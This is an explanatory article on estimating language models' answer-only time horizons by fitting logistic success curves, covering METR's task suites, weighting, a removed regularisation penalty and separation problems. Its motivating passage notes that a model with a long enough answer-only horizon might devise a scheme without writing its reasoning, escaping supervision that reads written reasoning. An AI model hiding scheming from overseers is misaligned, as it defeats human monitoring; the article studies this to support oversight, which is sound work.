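# Fitting success curves to estimate short time horizons for answer-only language model responses

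## What is an answer-only time horizon?

An answer-only time horizon measures how hard a problem a language model can solve when it must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first. Difficulty is measured by how long the problem takes a suitably skilled person, so a model with an answer-only 50% time horizon of 40 seconds solves about half of the problems that take such a person 40 seconds. It adapts a measure that METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025 for software tasks. METR lets models reason in writing and use tools on most of those tasks, and its horizons for recent models run to hours. Without written reasoning and tools, the horizon shrinks to seconds or a few minutes, and estimating it becomes a somewhat different statistical problem.

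A person who is comfortable with arithmetic needs perhaps half a minute to find the remainder when 47 × 23 is divided by 9. They multiply to get 1,081, notice that 1,080 is a multiple of 9, and answer 1. A language model with room to write would typically write out much the same steps, but under answer-only conditions the first thing it writes has to be the digit 1. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and they do a bounded amount of computation for each token. Written steps let a model spend more computation on a problem and keep its intermediate results where later tokens can use them. Without those steps, an intermediate result such as 1,081 can exist only in the numerical activity inside the network. The model may well not compute 1,081 at all, since it could work from the remainders of 47 and 23 instead, or guess.

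The half minute in this example is the time the person takes. The model may reply in under a second, and its speed does not affect the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the group's current estimates, explains that a horizon describes the difficulty of tasks and warns against reading it as the time a model spends working on them.

Researchers want to know a model's answer-only time horizon because it indicates how much the model can work out without writing down its reasoning. One way to supervise a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this catches only the thinking that appears in the text. If a model can do only a few seconds' worth of human thinking without writing, then a scheme that would take a person ten minutes to devise would probably have to appear somewhere in its writing. If its answer-only horizon is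 ten minutes, it might devise the same scheme without writing any of it down. Both inferences are loose, because a horizon is an average over a particular set of problems and skill at computing remainders doesn't imply skill at scheming, but a rough estimate is still more useful here than none.

### Human time, the success curve and the horizon

The *human time* of a task is the time a suitably skilled person takes to solve it, measured or estimated. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed several people on most tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who need 10 and 40 seconds, the geometric mean is 20 seconds, while the ordinary average is 25. They preferred the geometric mean because the times differed more by multiples than by fixed amounts, with a long tail of slow attempts,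 and because it predicted the models' success better. For tasks with no successful attempt, they used an estimate. Errors in both measured and estimated times carry over into the horizon.

"Suitably skilled" also needs a definition. METR's people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and they start each task without prior context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project. For a remainder problem, the person could be an ordinary adult or someone who does mental arithmetic for fun, and the two would give the same model quite different horizons.

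A *success curve* gives a model's probability of success as a function of human time. The most careful definition comes from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data. They fix a model and a task distribution D, meaning the population from which the tasks come. The success curve p(t) is then the expected result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) when the model makes one attempt at a task that someone has drawn at random from D among those with human time t. They assume that the curve falls strictly as t grows, so that it reaches each level of success only once and has an inverse. Their Definition 2.1 follows in one line. For any q between 0 and 1, the q-time horizon is

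p⁻¹(q),

the human time at which the success curve equals q. The 50% time horizon is p⁻¹(0.5), and the 80% time horizon is p⁻¹(0.8).

An invented model makes this concrete. Suppose that its answer-only success on arithmetic problems runs as follows.

| Human time | Probability of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 89% | 2.1 |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 1.4 |
| 20 seconds | 67% | 0.7 |
| 40 seconds | 50% | 0 |
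| 80 seconds | 33% | −0.7 |
| 160 seconds | 20% | −1.4 |

The model's 50% time horizon is 40 seconds and its 80% time horizon is 10 seconds. Its success rate falls gradually as problems take people longer, with no sharp drop at 40 seconds. It fails some problems that take a person 5 seconds and solves a fifth of those that take nearly three minutes, so the 50% horizon should not be read as a limit on what the model can do.

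The 50 percent success rate at the horizon is an average over tasks and over repeated attempts at the same task. A model could reach it by having an even chance on every problem, or by always solving half of the problems and never solving the other half. METR's data fall between these two cases. METR tested an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at the time to be about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One-token answers should vary even less between attempts, at least when the experimenter always takes the model's most probable answer. In that case, nearly all the randomness in the curve comes from which problems are in the set.

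### Log-odds and logarithmic time

The third column of the table gives the *log-odds* of success, which the usual estimation method uses instead of the percentages. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a success rate of 80 percent gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.4. A success rate of 50 percent gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and any lower rate gives negative log-odds.

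Probabilities are awkward to model with a straight line because any sloped line eventually predicts a success rate above 100 percent or below zero. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. They also stretch out the ends of the scale, which fits how ability tends to show in test results. Going from 50 to 80 percent adds about 1.4 to the log-odds, and adding the same amount again raises the success rate only to 94 percent.

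Human time also goes on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. METR's data make this nearly necessary because the tasks run from about 1 second to about 30 hours, a factor of roughly 100,000. On a linear axis, everything under 30 seconds would occupy the first 0.03 percent of the width. Answer-only work spans a much smaller range, perhaps from a couple of seconds to several minutes, so range is a weaker reason to use a logarithmic scale there. The better reason is that five extra seconds make a 5-second problem substantially harder but hardly change a two-minute problem, while doubling the time might add a similar amount of difficulty to each.

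In the invented table, the log-odds of success form an exact straight line against the logarithm of human time, falling by 0.7 with each doubling. Real data may not be this regular. A logistic fit assumes they are, so estimating the whole curve only requires estimating the two unknown numbers that define the line.

### One model, many horizons

The definition includes the task distribution D because the horizon depends on it. In January 2026, METR revised its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15, altering 53 others and moving to new evaluation software (METR, 2026). The 50% time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, that of an earlier version fell from 5.4 to 3.5, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214, although the models themselves had not changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs, and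 thinks it likely that the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. These shifts occurred even though the same group made both suites, within the same field and with most of the tasks in common. Across different kinds of valuable work, METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude.

The choice of tasks probably matters even more for answer-only responses, because a model can recall some answers instead of working them out. For example, one of METR's one-minute tasks is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A model that has seen the fact often enough in training can give it in one word, so a suite of such questions would yield a long answer-only horizon but show almost nothing about unwritten reasoning. The same model might have a horizon of a few seconds on a suite of multi-digit multiplications. Both horizons would be correct, but their relevance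 to oversight depends on the tasks, so a report of "a horizon of two minutes" is incomplete without a description of them.

A model's time horizon also depends on the conditions it runs under. When METR ran GPT-4o on the same set of tasks with its old and new evaluation software, the horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, but GPT-4o's task-by-task scores were significantly higher with the old software. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the model was somewhat sensitive to its surroundings, including the prompt. Forbidding written reasoning is a far larger change than switching evaluation software.

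### METR's three task suites

Most of the publicly documented experience with fitting success curves comes from METR's software tasks. The original collection had 170 tasks in three suites, whose tasks differ so much in length and format that it matters which suite a result is based on.

*Software atomic actions*, or SWAA, consists of 66 single-step items that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. They fall into five *task families*, groups of similar tasks on which a model's results tend to be correlated. Three families are multiple choice: picking a file, deciding which team should look into an alert, and choosing the right action for a request. For example, one item is to pick which of four files, including credentials.txt, is most likely to contain a password. The other two families are fill-in items, one with single words missing from code and the other with simple arithmetic.

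Kwa and colleagues timed METR employees on the SWAA items using a purpose-built web page, because their usual set-up added seconds or even tens of seconds of overhead, too much for a task that takes two seconds. The clock started after the general instructions and stopped when the person chose a response. Each multiple-choice item got four timed attempts, and each fill-in item got three. They wrote 71 items before running any model on them, then dropped those that more than one person had failed.

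METR built SWAA so that it could estimate time horizons for old models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task longer than a minute, and Megan Kinniment, one of the paper's authors, explained in the comments on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) that without SWAA there is no logistic curve to fit for such models. In the same discussion, Thomas Kwa said that one of the suite's problems was that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written many of the items. METR had not yet published the items, so outsiders could not rerun SWAA with written reasoning forbidden.

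SWAA is still the suite that comes closest to short, direct answers, though some models may have reasoned in writing before answering. Kwa and colleagues used a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some worked examples before the question, inside what they call a "simple prompting scaffold". If the examples go straight to the answer, a model will usually do the same, especially GPT-2, which only continues text. But a few-shot prompt doesn't prevent written reasoning. The models tested on SWAA also included o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before it replies, so its perfect score may not have come from answer-only responses. The SWAA results are therefore probably answer-only for the oldest models, but this is doubtful for the reasoning models.

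Models also soon got nearly all of the SWAA tasks right. GPT-2 scored 40 percent and davinci-002, the stand-in for GPT-3, scored 65 percent. The next model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, scored 95 percent, and every model from GPT-4 onward scored between 97 and 100 percent.

HCAST, the largest suite, contributed 97 tasks from 46 families to the original collection, with human times from about a minute to about 30 hours. The Wikipedia lookup is at the short end. A nine-minute task involves fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task involves writing a script that converts data between two formats using rules inferred from examples. All 73 tasks that METR added in 2026 came from HCAST, which brought the total to 228. RE-Bench contributed seven long research-engineering problems in machine learning, such as writing a fast routine for a graphics processor. Kwa and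 colleagues assigned each of these a flat eight hours.

On HCAST and RE-Bench, the models ran as agents. Software gave the model a command line and a Python interpreter, let it plan in writing, executed its command, showed it the result, and repeated this until the model submitted an answer or used up its allowance. GPT-4's time horizon of 3.6 minutes comes largely from runs of this kind, so it isn't an answer-only figure. Most HCAST tasks could not be put in answer-only form, because a model can't, for example, repair a file in one reply without opening it. An answer-only suite needs self-contained questions of the right task lengths, with short answers that a program can check.

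METR's collection has few tasks of those lengths. SWAA items mostly take 2 to 15 seconds and HCAST tasks mostly take more than 4 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits their ability to measure horizons within it. The invented model's 40-second horizon would fall in the gap, as would any real model's answer-only horizon of a minute or two.

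## How does a logistic fit turn answers into a horizon?

METR estimates a success curve by finding the straight line in log-odds that best matches a model's results. Converted to probabilities, this line is a logistic curve. METR writes the curve's formula with two unknown numbers, one of which is the 50% time horizon.

### The equation

For one model and one task, the formula is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

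Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope β is the rate at which the log-odds of success fall as ln t rises. The expression inside the outer brackets is the log-odds, which the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts into a probability.

When a task's human time t equals h, the difference ln h − ln t is zero. The log-odds are then zero for any value of β, and p = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, so h is itself the 50% time horizon.

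The same equation is easier to think about in terms of odds:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

Only the ratio of h to t matters, so both can be in seconds or both in minutes. With β = 1, halving a task's human time doubles the odds of success, and with β = 2 it quadruples them. The invented model with a 40-second horizon has a β of 1, so on a 10-second problem its odds are 40/10 = 4 and its success rate is 80 percent. A model with a very large β would solve nearly every problem shorter than its horizon and almost none that are longer. If β were close to zero, human time would hardly predict the model's success.

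Nguyen and Fithian write the log-odds as α − β log₂ t, which describes the same curve. The horizon is then 2^(α/β). Their β is the fall in log-odds for each doubling of human time, which is about 0.69 times the β that natural logarithms give. Published slopes are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm base.

### Scores, human times and weights

The fit needs a result, a human time and a weight for every task. The result comes from scoring each attempt 1 or 0. SWAA items are either right or wrong, but some of METR's longer software tasks give partial credit. Kwa and colleagues converted those partial scores to passes and failures using a threshold for each task. For HCAST tasks, the threshold was the target score that the people being timed had also tried to reach. Kwa and colleagues also tried keeping the partial scores, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% time horizon of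 nearly two hours. They thought this overstated the ability of recent models, since getting half marks on average is easier than matching a person half the time.

Answer-only questions with short answers mostly avoid this problem, but the experimenter still needs a rule for replies such as "one" when the expected answer is "1". A strict grading program would count a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure.

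METR makes several attempts at each task, about eight in the original study and six in its current procedure. The task's observed success rate, S, is the share of attempts that succeed. The fit uses the task's measured or estimated human time as t.

The weight deals with similar tasks. One HCAST family, for example, consists of making crosswords of different sizes. A model that can make a 3-by-3 crossword has a better than usual chance with a 5-by-5 one, so ten crossword tasks carry less information than ten unrelated tasks. Kwa and colleagues give each task in a family of n tasks the weight

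w = 1/√n.

A family of n tasks then has a total weight of n × 1/√n = √n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It would count as much as 16 if every task had equal weight, or as much as one if every family did. The square root is a compromise between these, which Nguyen and Fithian call a heuristic.

The choice of weights makes little difference on METR's software tasks, where families have between 1 and 20 members. METR reported in a March 2026 research note that dropping the weights changed the horizons by less than 10 percent. The choice could matter much more in an answer-only suite, because a short program can generate a thousand multiplication problems from one template. Even with square-root weights, that family would have the same total weight as about 32 unrelated questions.

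*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's logistic equation to problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing short programs. It leaves out the family weights because it treats each problem separately, with no obvious families to group them into.

### Choosing h and β

For each model, METR chooses the h and β that maximise the weighted log-likelihood:

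ℓ(h, β) = Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)].

The sum runs over all the tasks, and p is the probability that the formula gives for each task at the values of h and β being tried. If those values give p = 0.9 for a task with a single attempt, the term in square brackets is ln 0.9, or about −0.1, if the model solved the task, and ln 0.1, or about −2.3, if it failed. The total is closer to zero when the curve gives high probabilities to the observed results. Maximising ℓ therefore means finding the curve under which those results were most probable, with some tasks counting for more than others.

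Setting the derivatives of ℓ to zero shows what the best curve has to satisfy:

Σ w(S − p) = 0 and Σ w(S − p) ln t = 0.

The first condition requires the curve to predict the observed weighted total of successes. The second rules out a curve that matches this total by overestimating success on long tasks and underestimating it on short ones. With more than two task lengths, there is usually no direct formula for the solution, so a computer adjusts h and β until both conditions hold. The search is easy because the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the computer could get stuck when the line is written as α − β ln t.

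With every weight set to 1, the fit is ordinary maximum likelihood for attempts that succeed or fail independently. Real attempts are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if they were, a model's repeated attempts at a task would all have the same result about 60 percent of the time, but in METR's data this happened 83 percent of the time. They point out that the fitted curve can still be right despite this. Estimates of uncertainty are affected more, because treating repeated attempts as independent makes the data look more informative than they are.

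Answer-only attempts may agree even more often. METR's formula handles this reasonably well because it uses each task's success rate S, so extra attempts don't give a task more influence.

METR fits each model separately, so the log-likelihood for one model contains no results from any other. This keeps the method simple, but every model needs its own estimate of the slope, β, which can be noisy. METR also tested an alternative in which all the models share one slope. It left out one task family at a time, fitted the curves to the remaining tasks and compared the predictions with the results on the missing family. The shared slope predicted better than every other variant it tried, including separate slopes. Nguyen and Fithian split the tasks differently and found much the same, with the shared slope performing better on 11 of 12 measures.

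A shared slope seems especially useful for a small answer-only suite, which may have too few questions to estimate each model's slope reliably. The shared slope should come from other answer-only results, because the slopes in METR's data come mostly from agents that can plan in writing and use tools, and there is no particular reason to expect the same slope without those abilities.

### A fit by hand: data set A

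Data set A, a constructed example, shows the whole calculation. It has 40 unrelated questions, so every weight is 1, and the model makes one answer-only attempt at each. Half the questions take a suitably skilled person 2 minutes, and the other half take 8 minutes.

| Human time t | ln t | Solved | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.693 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 0.405 |
| 8 minutes | 2.079 | 4 of 20 | 20% | −1.386 |

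With only two task lengths, the best curve passes exactly through both observed success rates. The first condition above requires any excess of successes at one length to cancel a shortfall at the other. The second requires them to cancel again after each is multiplied by its own ln t. Since the two values of ln t differ, both conditions can hold only if the excess and the shortfall are zero. Fitting the curve therefore means drawing a straight line through two points on a plot of log-odds against ln t.

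Between 2 and 8 minutes, the log-odds fall by 0.405 + 1.386 = 1.792 while ln t rises by 1.386, so

β = 1.792/1.386 ≈ 1.29.

The horizon is where the log-odds reach zero. Starting from the 2-minute point they have to fall by 0.405, which takes a rise in ln t of 0.405/1.29 ≈ 0.314. This gives

ln h ≈ 0.693 + 0.314 = 1.007, and h ≈ e^1.007 ≈ 2.7 minutes.

The odds form gives a quick check. At 2 minutes, the odds of success are (2.74/2)^1.29, or about 1.5, which corresponds to 60 percent. At 8 minutes, they are (2.74/8)^1.29, or about 0.25, which corresponds to 20 percent.

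The log-likelihood also shows how strongly the data favour this estimate over another. A curve with h = 4 minutes and β = 1 predicts success rates of 67 and 33 percent, not far from the observed 60 and 20. Its log-likelihood is −24.5, against −23.5 for the best fit. The observed results are only about three times as probable under the best curve, so 40 answers hardly rule out a horizon of 4 minutes. The estimate of 2.7 minutes also depends on assuming a straight line, since none of the questions takes close to 2.7 minutes.

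Family weights can change the result considerably. Suppose 16 of the 2-minute questions were variants of one template, and the model solved 8 of them and all four of the other questions. The raw count is still 12 of 20. But each of the 16 variants now has a weight of 1/4, so the weighted success rate at 2 minutes is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75 percent. If the 8-minute questions stay as they were, the horizon rises from 2.7 to 3.7 minutes. With equal weight for each family, the success rate would be 90 percent and the horizon 4.7 minutes. METR's finding that weights hardly matter may therefore not hold for a suite dominated by a few templates.

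A suite with many different task lengths works the same way, but a straight line usually can't pass through every observed rate. The fitted line is a compromise among those rates, so tasks far from the horizon also affect where it crosses zero.

### The penalty that METR removed

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code maximised a slightly different quantity:

C × ℓ − β², with C = 10.

The second term is a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often add such terms, a practice called regularisation, to keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. METR regards this one as a mistake. It made every fitted curve somewhat too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's figures from January 2026, including the 214 minutes for GPT-5, predate the correction.

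The penalty affects only the second of the two conditions, so a shallower curve must still predict the right total number of successes. This is why one error could push horizons in both directions. In data set A, a penalty strong enough to pull β down from 1.29 to 1 would give predicted rates of 56 and 24 percent. The total would still be 16 successes, but the curve would cross 50 percent at 2.5 minutes instead of 2.7.

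A stronger model that solves 16 of the 2-minute questions and 8 of the 8-minute ones has a horizon of 5.8 minutes with the best slope and 6.3 minutes with a slope of 1. For both models, the flatter curve moves the horizon away from the middle of the task range, here 4 minutes. METR's weakest models have horizons near the short end of its suite and its strongest ones near the long end, so the same mechanism probably explains what METR saw.

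The penalty at METR's setting would barely affect data set A, reducing β to 1.23 and h from 2.74 to 2.70 minutes. Estimates for METR's strongest models were more sensitive to the penalty because few tasks lie beyond their horizons, so the results determine less precisely where the curve crosses 50 percent. The log-likelihood grows as tasks are added but the penalty does not, so a given value of C distorts the fit more for a small suite than for a large one with the same spread of results.

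Anyone fitting an answer-only horizon could easily repeat the mistake, because the popular Python library scikit-learn penalizes the slope by default. METR's code still includes the penalty, but with C set to 100,000, so it has no practical effect.

Kwa and colleagues tested different penalty strengths in 2025 and found that they had little effect on the growth of horizons across models. But few models at that time had horizons close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, and the penalty strength can distort a single model's horizon even if it hardly affects the trend.

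### How it differs from item response theory

METR adapted its equation from *item response theory*, a set of methods that psychologists and examiners use to analyse tests. These methods estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same table of right and wrong answers. A common version has the equation

p = σ(b(η − d)),

where η is the student's ability, d is the question's difficulty and b is a slope that belongs to the question. A question has a high estimated difficulty if students who do well elsewhere tend to get it wrong.

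Kwa and colleagues replace the difficulty d with ln t, so that it comes from human time and not from the models' answers. The ability η then becomes ln h, which converts directly into a horizon. They also fit a slope for each model instead of each task. For 228 tasks and 26 models, the size of the data set that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, these two changes reduce the number of values to estimate from 482 (a difficulty and a slope for each task, and an ability for each model) to 52 (an ability and a slope for each model).

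The difference matters most for questions that are quick for people but hard for models, or the reverse. Suppose a person can count the letters in a long word in 5 seconds, but nearly all models get it wrong when they must answer at once. Item response theory would rate the question as hard. In METR's method it remains a 5-second task, and each failure lowers the fitted success rate for very short tasks. Questions about facts that models remember but people must look up have the opposite effect.

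An item response model can handle both kinds of question better because it estimates how hard each question is for models. But its ability scores have no natural unit, and one model's score can change when another model's results are added. METR's horizons are in minutes, and each depends only on one model's results and the human times.

METR ties ability to human time. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress, uses item response theory without tying ability to an outside quantity. This lets it combine many benchmarks, but its scores are harder to interpret. METR's approach also gives up some tools for designing tests, such as Fisher information, which Kwa and colleagues mention. It measures how much can be learned from a question about models at a particular level of ability. An experimenter with a limited budget for timing people could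 use it to choose which answer-only questions to include.

Nguyen and Fithian combine the two approaches in one of their statistical models. A task's difficulty depends on its human time, with one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. They estimate these adjustments from the results of all 26 AI models. To get the success curve for one AI model, they average over the adjustments that a new task might have. On METR's software tasks, this statistical model predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope logistic fit on all 12 of their measures, although some of the margins were uncertain.

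Nguyen and Fithian also took the ability scores from their combined model, before any conversion into human time, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart. The rescaled scores were almost identical to the horizons from the logistic fit, and closer to them than the combined model's own horizons were. They suggest that the logistic fit may measure general ability on the task suite more than a time horizon in the strict sense. If the same holds for answer-only questions, a logistic fit could rank models quite well even where its figure in seconds or minutes is inaccurate.

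*BRIDGE* (2026) reverses METR's procedure and predicts human completion times from models' performance. It found that horizons doubled about every seven months, roughly the rate that Kwa and colleagues had reported using measured human times. For answer-only work, such a method could avoid having to time people on hundreds of very short questions. But the predicted times would be least trustworthy for questions like the letter-counting one, which models fail, because the method would predict that people need much longer than 5 seconds.

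## What happens when few tasks are shorter than the horizon?

Data set A had questions on both sides of the model's horizon. Its curve ran through 60 percent at 2 minutes and 20 percent at 8 minutes, so it had to cross 50 percent between those lengths. When every task is longer than the horizon, the success rate stays below 50 percent across the data. The fit still returns a horizon, because a sloping line of log-odds reaches zero, which corresponds to 50 percent success, if extended far enough. But that horizon depends heavily on the slope β, and a small suite gives only a rough estimate of β.

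Answer-only suites are especially likely to have few tasks shorter than the horizon. Problems that look like a serious test of reasoning often take a person several minutes, but a model that can't write out its reasoning may have a horizon well under a minute.

### Data set B

Like data set A, data set B has 20 unrelated questions at each of two lengths, with one answer-only attempt per question. The lengths are now 4 and 16 minutes.

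| Human time t | ln t | Solved | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 1.386 | 8 of 20 | 40% | −0.405 |
| 16 minutes | 2.773 | 4 of 20 | 20% | −1.386 |

The log-odds fall by 0.981 while ln t rises by 1.386, so β ≈ 0.708. Finding where the log-odds equal zero means extrapolating below the 4-minute point by 0.405/0.708 ≈ 0.573 in ln t. This gives ln h ≈ 0.813, or a horizon of about 2.3 minutes, although no question in the set takes less than 4 minutes.

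This estimate is sensitive to a few results on the longer questions. In the next table, each data set keeps its original results on the shorter questions, and only the number of longer questions the model solves changes.

| Longer questions solved | Horizon, data set A | Horizon, data set B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 2.5 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 4 of 20 | 2.7 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 6 of 20 | 3.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
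| 7 of 20 | 3.5 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 8 of 20 | 4.0 minutes | none |

Differences of this size often arise by chance. If the model's true success rate on the longer questions were 20 percent, its number of correct answers would differ from the expected 4 by two or more in about 40 percent of repeated tests. When that number changes by up to two in either direction, the estimated horizon ranges only from 2.5 to 3.1 minutes in data set A, but from 1.1 to 2.9 minutes in data set B.

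The horizon in data set B also moves the wrong way. A model that solves 6 of the 16-minute questions has done better than one that solves 4, yet its estimated horizon is less than half as long. The reason is visible if the horizon is written in terms of the shorter length, t₁, and the log-odds of success there, L₁:

ln h = ln t₁ + L₁/β.

Extra successes on the longer questions flatten the line, which makes β smaller and L₁/β larger in absolute value. In data set A, L₁ is positive, so the horizon rises from 2 minutes, but it can't pass 8 minutes unless the model solves more than half of the 8-minute questions. In data set B, L₁ is negative, so the horizon falls from 4 minutes, and there are no shorter questions to limit how far it falls.

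If data set B has 8 successes at each length, the fitted line is flat and never crosses 50 percent. If it has 9 at the longer length instead, β is negative and the line rises to 50 percent at 62 minutes. Taken literally, this fit means the model would fail most questions shorter than that and solve most longer ones.

A small set of real tasks can also make it unclear whether models succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. In 2025, abstractapplic tried to repeat METR's analysis using only the HCAST software tasks that METR classed as fully private, which left 32 of the original 170. Thomas Kwa replied that with so few tasks it was hard to tell whether longer tasks were harder among those that take humans up to an hour. The growth in horizons across models also became uncertain. METR's script failed with errors on this subset because the trend in horizons over time sometimes came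 out negative. When Kwa suppressed the errors and extrapolated the 2024–2025 trend, the 80 percent interval for the arrival of AI with a one-month horizon ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

### Where METR's tasks run out

Even METR's full suite has few tasks that take between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, because most SWAA items are shorter and most HCAST tasks are longer. The three oldest models that Kwa and colleagues tested have horizons at different points relative to this gap.

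| Model | Success on SWAA | Success on HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 0% (assumed) |
| davinci-002 (GPT-3) | 65% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 95% | 1% |

GPT-2 is the closest to data set B. Its estimated horizon is 2 seconds, at the bottom of the range that contains most SWAA items, so few tasks are shorter. GPT-2 also couldn't take in enough text to attempt HCAST. Kwa and colleagues gave it zeros on those tasks because the far more capable davinci-002 had scored zero, and they found that removing these zeros made a negligible difference.

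In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) conceded that SWAA is of lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, but argued that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds. This is reasonable for METR's purpose of measuring growth over several orders of magnitude. But a sixfold disagreement would make an estimate of one particular model's answer-only horizon nearly useless.

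The crossing point for davinci-002 probably lies among the longer SWAA items, so this model has tasks on both sides of it. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, it lies largely in the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks. A crude calculation shows how uncertain this makes the estimate. If all the SWAA items took 6 seconds and all the HCAST tasks took 4 minutes, a line through success rates of 95 and 1 percent would cross 50 percent at about 25 seconds. If the HCAST tasks took 30 minutes instead, it would cross at 56 seconds. The real fit is better because it uses each task's own length, but it has few results in the gap to correct the line.

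The two suites also differ in format, because only HCAST tasks require the model to issue commands to a computer. Kwa and colleagues saw davinci-002 fail to write these commands in the required form even after a reminder, and noticed a jump in models' success rates between the two suites. Some of the drop between the suites may therefore come from format, but the fit would attribute all of it to length. An answer-only suite would have the same problem if its short questions were all arithmetic and its long ones were all logic puzzles.

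The clearest measured case of a horizon shorter than every task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in public software projects. Annotators had sorted its tasks into four time ranges, and Kwa and colleagues assigned each range a single length, the shortest being 3.9 minutes. The fitted horizons were shorter still, at 0.83 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 1.18 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. On METR's own suite, the same models had horizons of 6.4 and 8.6 minutes, more than seven times as long. GPT-4o's horizon on SWE-bench Verified was about 6 minutes, within the range of task lengths, and its horizons on the two suites differed by a factor of only 1.5.

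Extrapolation is probably not the only cause. METR's testers took far longer on four of the shortest tasks than the annotators had expected, and underestimates like these would also shorten the horizons of weak models. But because no task was shorter than 3.9 minutes, the results could not show whether 0.83 minutes was a sensible figure.

Strong models have the opposite problem, with few tasks longer than their horizons. Near either end of a suite's range of task lengths, a few results can strongly affect the estimated horizon. In a March analysis, METR (2026) refitted its curves without the publicly available tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than about 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributed almost all of the difference to a handful of long RE-Bench tasks on which the model had done well.

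### When successes and failures do not overlap

A gap in task lengths can also make the fit fail because no slope is best. Suppose that a model solves all 20 questions that take 30 seconds and none of the 20 that take 2 minutes. A curve with a horizon of 1 minute and β = 1 gives these results a log-likelihood of −16.2. Raising β improves this to −8.9 at β = 2, −1.2 at β = 5, and −0.04 at β = 10. The log-likelihood approaches zero, its highest possible value, but never reaches it, so a steeper curve can always fit better.

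The successes and failures here divide cleanly at some human time, which statisticians call *separation*. No finite slope fits best, and the horizon is also undetermined. With a steep enough curve, a horizon of 40 seconds fits these results as well as one of 90 seconds, because no question falls in between.

The maximum likelihood estimates for a logistic fit are all finite only when successes and failures overlap. Albert and Anderson proved this general result in 1984, and Kosmidis and Firth (2018) set it out in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*. Data without overlap fall into two classes. In complete separation, some boundary has all the successes on one side and all the failures on the other. In quasi-complete separation, the division is clean except for results exactly on the boundary.

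Quasi-complete separation occurs easily when many questions share one estimated length. If a model solves everything under a minute, fails everything over a minute and has mixed results at exactly one minute, β still grows without limit, but the horizon settles at one minute. The data then determine the 50 percent point but not how gradually success declines around it.

Software may not warn the user about any of this. Kosmidis and Firth used a logistic model to estimate the strength of basketball teams from 262 games early in the 2014–15 season. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so their estimated strength should have been minus infinity. A standard program reported −19.24 with a standard error of 845 and raised no error. Taken at face value, these numbers showed no clear difference between the 76ers and the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

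In such cases, the number the program reports depends largely on when it stops searching, according to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, a simulation study of logistic regression. The study also found that discarding separated data sets doesn't solve the problem. Even when they made up only about 5 percent of the simulations, removing them had a large effect on the apparent bias and on the width of the confidence intervals. An experimenter who refits a success curve to thousands of resampled data sets and discards the failed fits runs the same risk.

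Separation becomes likely when effects are strong and the data contain little information, according to *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*. For the invented model with a 40-second horizon, the chance of complete or quasi-complete separation is about 41 percent with one question at each of the six lengths from 5 to 160 seconds, including cases where the model solves everything or nothing. The chance falls to about 11 percent with two questions at each length and below 1 percent with four. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found a similar decline in simulated drug trials, where 18 percent of runs with 49 patients were completely separated, compared with 3.4 percent of runs with 98 patients and none with 490.

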